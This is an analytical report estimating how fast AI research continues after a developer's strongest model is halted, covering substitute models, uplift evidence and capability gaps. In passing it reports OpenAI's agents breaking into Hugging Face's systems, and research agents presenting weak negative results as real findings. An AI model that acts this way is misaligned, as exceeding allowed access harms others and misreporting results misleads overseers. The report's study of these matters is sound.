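# How Fast AI Research Continues After a Developer's Strongest Model Is Halted

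## What a halt stops and what stays in use

Companies that build AI models use their existing models to help build the next ones. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text and computer code on request. A halt order is an instruction to stop using one or more trained models, issued by a government or by the company itself. When a halt order covers a developer's strongest model, its researchers lose a tool, but seldom their only one. How much their research slows depends largely on what they use instead.

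Suppose a laboratory has to stop using its best model. The staff switch to the previous one, which the laboratory trained six months earlier and still has on its servers. The older model makes more mistakes and stops sooner on long jobs, so they check its work more often and split the jobs into smaller pieces. Experiments that were already running continue. Research goes on more slowly, and the open question is whether it slows by a few per cent or by half.

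### How AI models take part in AI research

Much of AI research is a search for algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and assembling the data), running them, and analysing the results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides it more finely in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is modelled on the catalogue of occupations and tasks that economists use for the US economy. Epoch lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI does. A rating of 2 means the AI speeds up parts of a task that a person leads, and a rating of 4 means it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises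 and approves. Epoch concedes that the ratings are subjective.

AI has automated coding more than other parts of research. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged in May 2026. Much of it was written by agents, which are models set up to run code, read the result and try again without a person at each step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's research agents by Epoch's phases. In January 2026 research and infrastructure code dominated. By August output had grown in every phase, noticeably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

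One experiment suggests how far AI agents can get on a research goal that people have set. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. The score ranged from what the weak supervisor achieves alone to what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of that gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

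People still matter most in choosing goals. Anthropic asked various Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path. The best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged both tests, so the results call for some caution. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Agents there also need steering on longer jobs. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

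Research also depends on computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats research effort as a combination of human researchers, AI running on inference compute (computing power used to run trained models) and experiment compute (computing power used for test training runs). It cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of its products. A better coding model writes an experiment faster, but running the experiment still takes computing power.

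These limits interact through Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that do not get faster cap its overall pace. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI cannot speed up, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the project's speed. Anthropic has already run into this, since its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

Cunningham and colleagues model the AI part of research effort as the model's capability multiplied by the inference compute that runs it. A halt order lowers the capability but leaves the laboratory its people, its experiment compute and even the machines that ran the halted model. This is the main reason to expect the laboratory to keep much of its speed. How much speed it keeps is harder to estimate from outside, because Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much of their research budgets laboratories spend on inference.

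### What researchers can switch to

A substitute model is any model that researchers can still use after the halt. There are four kinds, and the important difference for a halt order is who can take them away.

- A predecessor is the same developer's earlier and weaker model. The developer holds its parameters (the numbers that training sets, also called weights) and can go back to it within days or hours, unless the order covers it too.
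- A smaller sibling is a cheaper, less capable model from the same developer and roughly the same generation. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude in small, medium and large versions named Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The developer controls access here as well. If the reason for the halt is a fault in how the whole generation learned, the sibling may have the fault too.
- A rival's model reaches the laboratory through an API, the paid interface through which a developer lets outsiders use a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The rival can refuse, ration or end that access. The halted laboratory would also be sending its code and its unfinished ideas to a competitor, which some laboratories will presumably not accept at any price.
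- An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run it, a large AI laboratory certainly has the hardware, and nobody can withdraw it. A government can still forbid a laboratory to use it, but enforcing that means checking what runs on the laboratory's own machines, since there is no outside service to switch off.

An order against one named model leaves all four substitutes available, and an order against every model of one developer leaves the rival's model and the open-weight model. Researchers can also write code with one substitute and analyse results with another, so they can work at least as fast as they could with the best single substitute.

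### Customers, staff and the next model

A halt order can stop customers from using a trained model, stop the developer's own staff from using it, or stop the training of its successor. An order can do any one of these without the others, and each affects research speed very differently.

Ending customer use costs the developer revenue and slows outsiders who relied on the model, but it doesn't necessarily affect the developer's own researchers. Their work with the model is internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models for its own research and engineering, whether or not the public has access to them. Internal use often begins before release, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An order that bans sales but allows internal use could therefore leave the developer's research speed unchanged. Real orders can restrict both kinds of use. Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced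 to disable Fable 5 after US directive* reports that in June 2026 a US directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to withdraw both models from all customers.

Internal use is also the hardest of the three for outsiders to see. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers use such systems internally first, so much research could become automated without outsiders knowing. They find that existing mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own AI research or do not specify which indicators to report.

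When a halt applies to training, staff keep their current best model as a tool but lose the next one. OpenAI did something like this in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback, on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI says this "did not halt all research" and that some workloads resumed under stronger controls while others stayed paused. Chan and colleagues say a large training run can take three months or more. They suggest that governments prepare ways to pause specific AI research workloads, which would allow narrower halts than a ban on a whole model.

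Internal use and training partly overlap, because models now write training code, generate some of the training data and help monitor the runs. A halt on internal use therefore also delays the successor, even if its training is still allowed. The rest of the estimate is about the size of that delay, which depends mainly on internal use.

### Residual research speed and its floor

Residual research speed is research speed after a halt divided by research speed just before it. A value of 1 means no slowdown, and 0 means a full stop.

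"Speed" here means the pace of research progress as a whole, which many published figures do not measure. Uplift is how many times faster work goes with AI help than without it, and uplift on single tasks can be far larger than uplift on overall research progress because of Amdahl's law. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff labour would have to run about five times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress. Using a task figure in the calculation below therefore gives much too large a slowdown.

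The numbers in this example are invented. The laboratory that lost its model on Friday did research 1.5 times as fast with that model as it would without any AI, and it works 1.4 times as fast with the predecessor. Its residual research speed is therefore 1.4 / 1.5, or about 0.93. In a three-month halt of 91 days, it does as much research as it would have done in about 85 days with the halted model.

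The same halt looks more severe when measured by the benefit from AI alone. That benefit has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, so the laboratory has lost a fifth of it but only 7% of its research speed. The 7% figure is the relevant one for how fast AI research continues.

The speed without AI sets a floor. Researchers can always decline to use a bad substitute, so in the worst case they work as they would with no AI at all, and the residual research speed is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. In general the floor is 1 divided by the uplift of the halted model on research progress as a whole:

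| Uplift on research as a whole, before the halt | Floor of residual research speed | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 67% |

Anyone who thinks that AI speeds up research by only 10% has to accept that removing every model, with no substitute, would slow it by at most about 9%. So expecting a halt to slow research a lot means believing that AI already contributes a lot. As models take over more of the steps that people now do, the floor falls towards zero.

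The floor holds only if a laboratory can go back to working without AI as well as if it had never changed its habits, which is doubtful, at least for the first weeks. OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance has dropped in 2026 as agents have taken over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Anthropic quotes an employee who had not personally written any code for about five months. If a laboratory like these suddenly lost all its models, it could run below its calculated floor until people rebuilt the old arrangements.

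That situation is unlikely in practice because of open-weight models. Suppose the best open-weight model would give the invented laboratory a speed of 1.3. An order that removes all of the developer's own models and its access to rivals' models would still leave a residual research speed of 1.3 / 1.5, or 0.87. Reducing it to 0.67 would require a ban on all use of AI for research. Keeping it below 0.67 for long would require limits on something other than the use of models, such as experiments or training.

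### One developer or the whole industry

Everything so far concerns the developer whose model is halted. The industry as a whole can slow by a very different amount. For example, if the halted laboratory produces a quarter of all progress in AI research and nobody else is affected, a 7% slowdown at the laboratory (a residual research speed of 0.93) slows the industry by less than 2%, to about 0.98.

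A halt can slow down or speed up research elsewhere, contrary to the assumption that nobody else is affected. If the order also ends customer use, other laboratories and universities that used the halted model through its API slow down too. Developers that learn from the leader's published methods have less to learn from. Rivals may speed up by winning the halted laboratory's customers or hiring its staff.

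If the industry is instead measured by its best model at any given time, the effect of a halt depends on how far ahead the halted laboratory was. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory alone "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a coordinated one. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it would be among the companies pausing, but the arithmetic supports it for a complete stop. A laboratory with a three-month lead over an equally fast rival loses that lead in three months if it stops completely. If it continues at 0.67 of its rival's speed, the floor, it loses a third of a month of its lead every month, and the lead lasts nine months. At 0.93, the lead lasts almost four years, which is much further ahead than such a calculation can sensibly look. Losing one model while keeping a good predecessor would hardly change which laboratory leads.

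Developers' actual leads over one another may be short. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the top models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other in March 2026, on a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, which means its model should win about 53% of the votes between the two. Votes on chat answers are weak evidence of usefulness in research, and the ranking may have changed in the half year since. Still, if the leaders are anywhere near that close, an order halting one developer's strongest model can achieve its purpose inside that laboratory, such as keeping a model its owners cannot control away from their own research systems, and barely change the industry's pace.

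## Estimating how much research speed the strongest model adds

Halting a model can slow research only by as much as the model was speeding it up. The total uplift from all of a laboratory's AI tools sets the floor on its research speed after the halt, so the estimate starts with that total. The strongest model adds less than this, because its predecessor would still provide much of the same help. How much less depends on the capability gap between the two models.

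Nobody has measured total uplift directly, because that would take two matching laboratories, one of which worked without AI for months. The existing evidence is indirect, and the best-designed studies were done in settings least like an AI laboratory.

### Controlled trials

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran a trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects and recorded how long each one took. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, so that a difference in average times would reflect the AI and not the choice of task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. That is an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84.

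The tools in that trial are long out of date, so its figure is now only of historical interest. The trial also showed that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable, which still matters for the surveys below.

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported on it the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These results correspond to uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect.

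Becker and colleagues don't trust these numbers, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the study. Many developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. These problems likely bias the estimated speedup downwards, so METR (2026) treats it as a probable lower bound for these developers.

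Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because developers who use agents often work on something else while the agent runs.

The trials support a modest speedup on coding tasks with late-2025 tools, but its size is unknown. Models have improved a lot since then, and maintaining open-source software is a different job from AI research. METR is considering randomising people instead of tasks, so that each participant works either always or never with AI. That would stop developers from holding back tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part.

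### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks) reported a roughly fourfold uplift, as staff estimated it in a survey. Later figures are higher still. In informal polls on the company's internal chat in October 2026, staff put themselves at around 12 times as productive with the most capable internal model as they would be without AI. That is double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

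These numbers are probably much too high as estimates of research speed, and the fourfold figure is probably much too high even for individual productivity. Respondents have to compare their week with an imagined week without AI, and METR's first trial showed that people can be bad at this. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) criticized a similar staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

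The answers also mix time saved with work that nobody would otherwise have done. A task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand counts as a tenfold speed-up, but if the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on it, the gain is only the value of the result, which may be very small. Some developers in METR's second trial said they had changed the kinds of tasks they worked on to suit the AI.

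Even if staff estimated their own speedup accurately, the company as a whole would not speed up by the same factor. This is partly why METR called the twelvefold polls very weak evidence. Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold gain in staff labour doubles overall progress. If so, a real fourfold gain would nearly double progress, and a real twelvefold gain would much more than double it. In August 2026, with better models than Mythos Preview in use, Anthropic was still saying publicly that its progress had not sped up by a factor of 2.

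### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish measures of how much of their research AI does. These are better evidence than opinions because they record work, but each company reports on itself, and none of them measures research speed.

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is the share of the code its staff merged in May 2026 that was written by AI. It doesn't measure how long people spent checking that code or whether they needed all of it. A laboratory whose AI writes twice as much code as the job requires would score higher without finishing its research any sooner.

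Anthropic's index of research automation comes closer. It estimates the share of AI research work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries out the work while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how the models judge could move the index. Even if the ratings are right, the work that Claude leads may not be what was slowing the research.

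In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that threshold and still be used for only a small part of the research. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports a figure the company gave the same day, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures the amount of agent work, and an agent's day may be worth much less than a researcher's. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

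### How fast the models themselves improve

Instead of studying tasks or staff, researchers can examine whether a developer's models are improving faster than they used to, and whether AI is the reason. This evidence is the most relevant to a halt, but it doesn't come from an experiment, and attributing the faster progress to AI requires judgement.

For most of 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. Its August risk report said "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less firm. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup above 2 plausible. In September the company found no sustained doubling of its development pace that it could attribute to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential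 RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's system cards that autumn gave a speedup of at least 1.5 (for Claude Opus 5.5) and then about 1.7 (for Claude Haiku 5.5).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside estimate on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and had access to data on training compute and to the scores of unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is a factor of about 2, and it thinks the true value could lie anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR explained that Anthropic's estimate of 1.7 was lower because it left out new models the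 company had not yet released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI the pace would now be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18. The uplift from AI is then 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. This is relative to March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic already had some AI help, so the uplift over no AI at all should be a little higher. METR's first trial suggests that the early help did not add much speed.

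The factor of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's interpretation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown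 Calls*, 2026).

However, the estimate may understate how much speed the newest model adds. A model that finished training in October cannot have helped to build earlier models. The past year's pace reflects the tools that staff had during that year, while a halt would remove the best tool they have now.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives automation a smaller role at his own company. In his essay of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he mainly calls for developers to agree on a common ceiling based on measures such as log-perplexity. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in text held back from its training, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models score below 0.8. In a footnote described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*,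 OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

Pachocki has no obvious motive to downplay automation, since the same essay warns that AI-driven research could bring an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027. Methods that people began developing years ago could also plausibly be producing results now, regardless of who writes the code. If "mainly" means more than half, and OpenAI's pace also doubled, the uplift there would be below 2/1.5, or 1.33.

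He and METR do not necessarily disagree, because they are looking at different things at different companies. Log-perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. AI could therefore be greatly speeding up the later stages of training without changing OpenAI's curve. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, also worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. METR ruled out only training compute as the cause at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's "compute" could include more experiment compute, which speeds up research without automating any of it.

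### From faster tasks to faster research

Staff who feel 12 times as productive can work in a company that moves less than twice as fast, and Amdahl's law explains most of the difference. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a project's time by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the uplift on the whole project is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 working days without AI, with 40 spent on coding and analysing results, 35 on experiments, and 25 on choosing what to do and discussing it. AI then makes the coding and analysis four times as fast, so *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 4. The formula gives a speedup of 1/(0.6 + 0.1), or 1.43, for the whole project. This is smaller than the fourfold speedup on coding and analysis solely because AI does not speed up the other 60 days of work.

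Review reduces the speedup further, because someone has to read what the AI wrote and check the analysis, work that the old version of the project didn't require. Suppose this takes 6 days.

The last loss comes from experiment compute. When everyone writes experiments faster, more of them wait for the same machines. If the queue stretches the experiments from 35 days to 42, the whole project takes 83 days:

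| Days spent on | No AI | Faster coding | With review | With a longer queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and analysis | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewing AI work | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Experiments | 35 | 35 | 35 | 42 |
| Choosing and discussing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 76 | 83 |
| Uplift | 1 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.20 |

A better coding model would speed up this project only a little. If AI made the coding 12 times as fast instead of four, the total would fall from 83 days to about 76 and the uplift would rise from 1.20 to 1.31. The share of the work that AI speeds up matters far more than how much it speeds up that share. By the same formula, if the 26% of research that Claude leads once took 26% of the time and now took none, the uplift from that alone would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35.

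The formula is too pessimistic in one respect because it holds the project fixed. Laboratories reorganize their work around tasks that have become easier. They can test an idea on a small model before using much compute on it, catch bugs before a run starts, or use agents to watch runs and stop the bad ones early. All of these shorten the 35 days that the example assumes can't be shortened. If METR's figures are about right, something like this must already be happening at Anthropic, because faster coding alone would be unlikely to produce an uplift of 1.6.

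### A range for total uplift

The estimate depends mostly on two numbers, how much the pace has risen and how much of the rise AI caused. The same arithmetic as for METR's central figure gives the uplift for other values. Pachocki gives no percentage, so the 40% column is an invented stand-in for his view.

| Pace of improvement compared with before | Uplift if AI caused 80% of the rise | Uplift if AI caused 40% of the rise |
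|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 times | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.4 |

A defensible range for a leading developer in late 2026 is an uplift of 1.2 to 2, with about 1.5 as a middle value. The floor of residual research speed is then between 0.5 and 0.83, so even removing every AI tool would slow research by between a sixth and a half. The uplift could be below 1.2 if the benchmarks exaggerate the acceleration. thezvi writes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. An uplift well above 2 would require both the upper end of METR's range and a further reason to think the newest models help much more than last year's did. Developers further behind, with weaker models and less compute to run them on, are probably nearer the bottom of the range.

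This range measures how fast models improve, and part of that improvement comes from larger training runs, which don't depend on AI assistance. If larger runs accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier pace, METR's central figures would imply an uplift of about 2.1 on the research part alone, rather than 1.6. The lower figure is the relevant one for a government that wants to know how quickly a developer's models will keep improving after a halt, if the order lets training continue.

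The most useful data for narrowing the range would come from an experiment that a large laboratory could easily run. When a new model is ready for internal use, the laboratory would give it to randomly chosen teams first and compare their progress with that of the other teams over a month or two. This would measure nearly what a halt removes, which is the strongest model's contribution over its predecessor. The experiment would have some of the problems of METR's trials, but staff would have much less reason to drop out because nobody would have to work without AI.

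Records of where project time goes and how long experiments wait for machines would replace the invented numbers in the example above. Scores for other developers' unreleased models would show whether Anthropic's acceleration is typical. Anthropic has also promised its own analysis of its pace, which will help outsiders most if it includes some of the evidence the company redacted from METR's analysis.

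## Measuring how far each substitute falls short

The capability gap between a halted model and its substitute can be almost nothing if the developer has a nearly equal model on its servers, or many months of progress if staff have to use an open-weight model.

### Gaps on the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most convenient measure of a capability gap because it scores models from every major developer on one scale. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). It also uses index scores to estimate a model's results on each benchmark, or standard set of test tasks. A few extra points bring a large improvement on some benchmarks and hardly any on others, so a five-point gap doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in ability.

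The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gap equals about 26 days of progress at that pace.

In Epoch AI's records, a new model took first place on the index 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the typical leader stayed there for about seven weeks. In eight of those cases OpenAI overtook its own earlier model, so the lead changed companies only nine times. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. On average, each new leader scored about two points higher than the last. Unless a halt comes right after an unusually large jump, the halted model is probably only slightly better than the model that led a few weeks earlier.

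The table gives an example of each kind of substitute from July to September 2026 and the gap between each example and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The scores come from Epoch's records, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each gap in months is the gap in points divided by 14 and multiplied by 12.

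| Substitute | Example, July to September 2026 | Gap | Gap to Claude Fable 5.2 (174 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-6 Astra | 4 points, 3 months | 10 points, 9 months (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Smaller sibling | GPT-5.6 Terra in place of GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 points, 2 months | unclear (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Nearest rival's model | Claude Fable 5.1 in place of GPT-6 Astra | 2 points, 2 months | 8 points, 7 months (GPT-6 Astra) |
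| Best open-weight model | Kimi K3 in place of Claude Fable 5 | 5 points, 4 months | 17 points, 14 months (Kimi K3) |

Fable 5.2 is an unusually large jump. It scored six points above the best score of about 168 that Epoch's trend, fitted to earlier models, predicted for mid-November. Anthropic's Opus line made more typical gains of 5, 1, 2 and 4 points in its updates from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.

The November gaps are upper limits, because better substitutes than those in the last column already exist. OpenAI and Google released new models within ten days of Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and developers have published stronger open-weight models since Kimi K3 came out in July. Anthropic's best substitute is probably Opus 5.5, not Fable 5.1. On FrontierSWE v2, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reports 69.9% for Fable 5.2, 62.3% for Opus 5.5 and 56.3% for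 Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 closes almost half the gap between the two Fable models, although Anthropic sells it as the lower tier.

Gaps of one or two points could be noise, given the index's error margins. GPT-5.6 Sol has scored both 161 and 162 in different Epoch publications. Epoch also changed the index's statistical method this year, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

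A gap in months can mean the time between two releases or the time it usually takes to make the same gain in ability. Fable 5.1 came out only ten weeks before Fable 5.2, but the 10 points between them equal about nine months of progress at the usual pace. Anthropic's staff worked without the stronger model recently enough that they should remember how to do it, but they would still lose about nine months' worth of ability. An estimate of lost research speed should start from the points, because those don't depend on how fast the industry was moving.

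The closest substitute may often be the smaller model from the same generation. In OpenAI's GPT-6 generation, the top model is Astra and the cheaper one is Sol, although Sol was the name of the top model in the GPT-5.6 generation. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost per task. OpenAI chose which benchmarks to publish, so the real gap may be larger. But OpenAI also says that many of its employees turn to Sol first, for both technical and other work. If so, halting Astra would barely affect their work, slowing only the harder jobs they pass on to it.

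### The open-weight lag

Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. Its scores for the summer of 2026 fit that estimate. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, scored 157.3. The first model to beat that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released 4.4 months earlier.

The lag was quite different at other times. A month before Kimi K3, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which scored 152.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level almost seven months earlier. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was released only about five weeks after the first model that outscored it. Developers publish strong open-weight models in bursts, so how much a laboratory loses by falling back on one depends partly on which week the halt order arrives.

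The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the open-weight lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, and warns against extending that figure to other abilities. A hacking attempt either works or fails, so an agent can keep trying. Much of AI research has no such clear signal, so a weaker model could fall further behind there.

### Why one score can mislead about research

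An index averages over many subjects, and a researcher needs some of them much more than others. In Lee's breakdown of the September scores, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. If OpenAI had halted Astra then and switched to Fable 5.1, its staff would have had a model that scored two points lower overall but three points higher in software engineering.

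Even the overall gap depends on which tests go into the average. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, replaced its combined index twice within about a week in September. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 in the first version and by 57 to 55 in the second, and that both scored 53 in the third, although neither model had changed.

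The gap also depends on how much the models reason before they answer. Users can set this, and more reasoning costs more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis index at 65. That score is for its maximum setting. One setting lower, the leading models all tie at 62, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents all day probably doesn't use the maximum setting for most of them, so it might lose nothing by switching models for routine work.

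A substitute that scores well can also be unpleasant to work with. GPT-6.2 puts OpenAI second on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, yet most of the user feedback Zvi collected on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Zvi's readers aren't a representative sample, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company needs to do more to make its models nice to work with. Staff who moved to such a model would spend extra time checking that it had done what they asked.

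These problems are likely to get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude for METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### A trial on unpublished research questions

Two studies from 2026 tested models on research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Before either paper was public, they gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for computing chips, and web access. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

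The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. They spent less than half of their budget.

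Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. The clearest difference was that this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could no longer use (Buntz, 2026, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*).

GPT-5.6 Sol scores about three points higher than Opus 4.8 on the Epoch index but apparently did no better on this project. This suggests that switching to a weaker substitute makes little difference on work that both models can do, such as the engineering, or on work that neither can do, such as judging whether a question has really been answered. The switch slows the work in between. A single rerun is weak evidence, especially since the agent software changed along with the model. The graders also knew that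 AI had written the papers, and Buntz notes that members of the core team have publicly argued that AI will not soon be able to improve itself unaided. Both could have lowered the grades, but neither is a reason to expect the grading to favor one model over the other.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research judgement, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, separately from coding. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who directed the same coding agent with the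 same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

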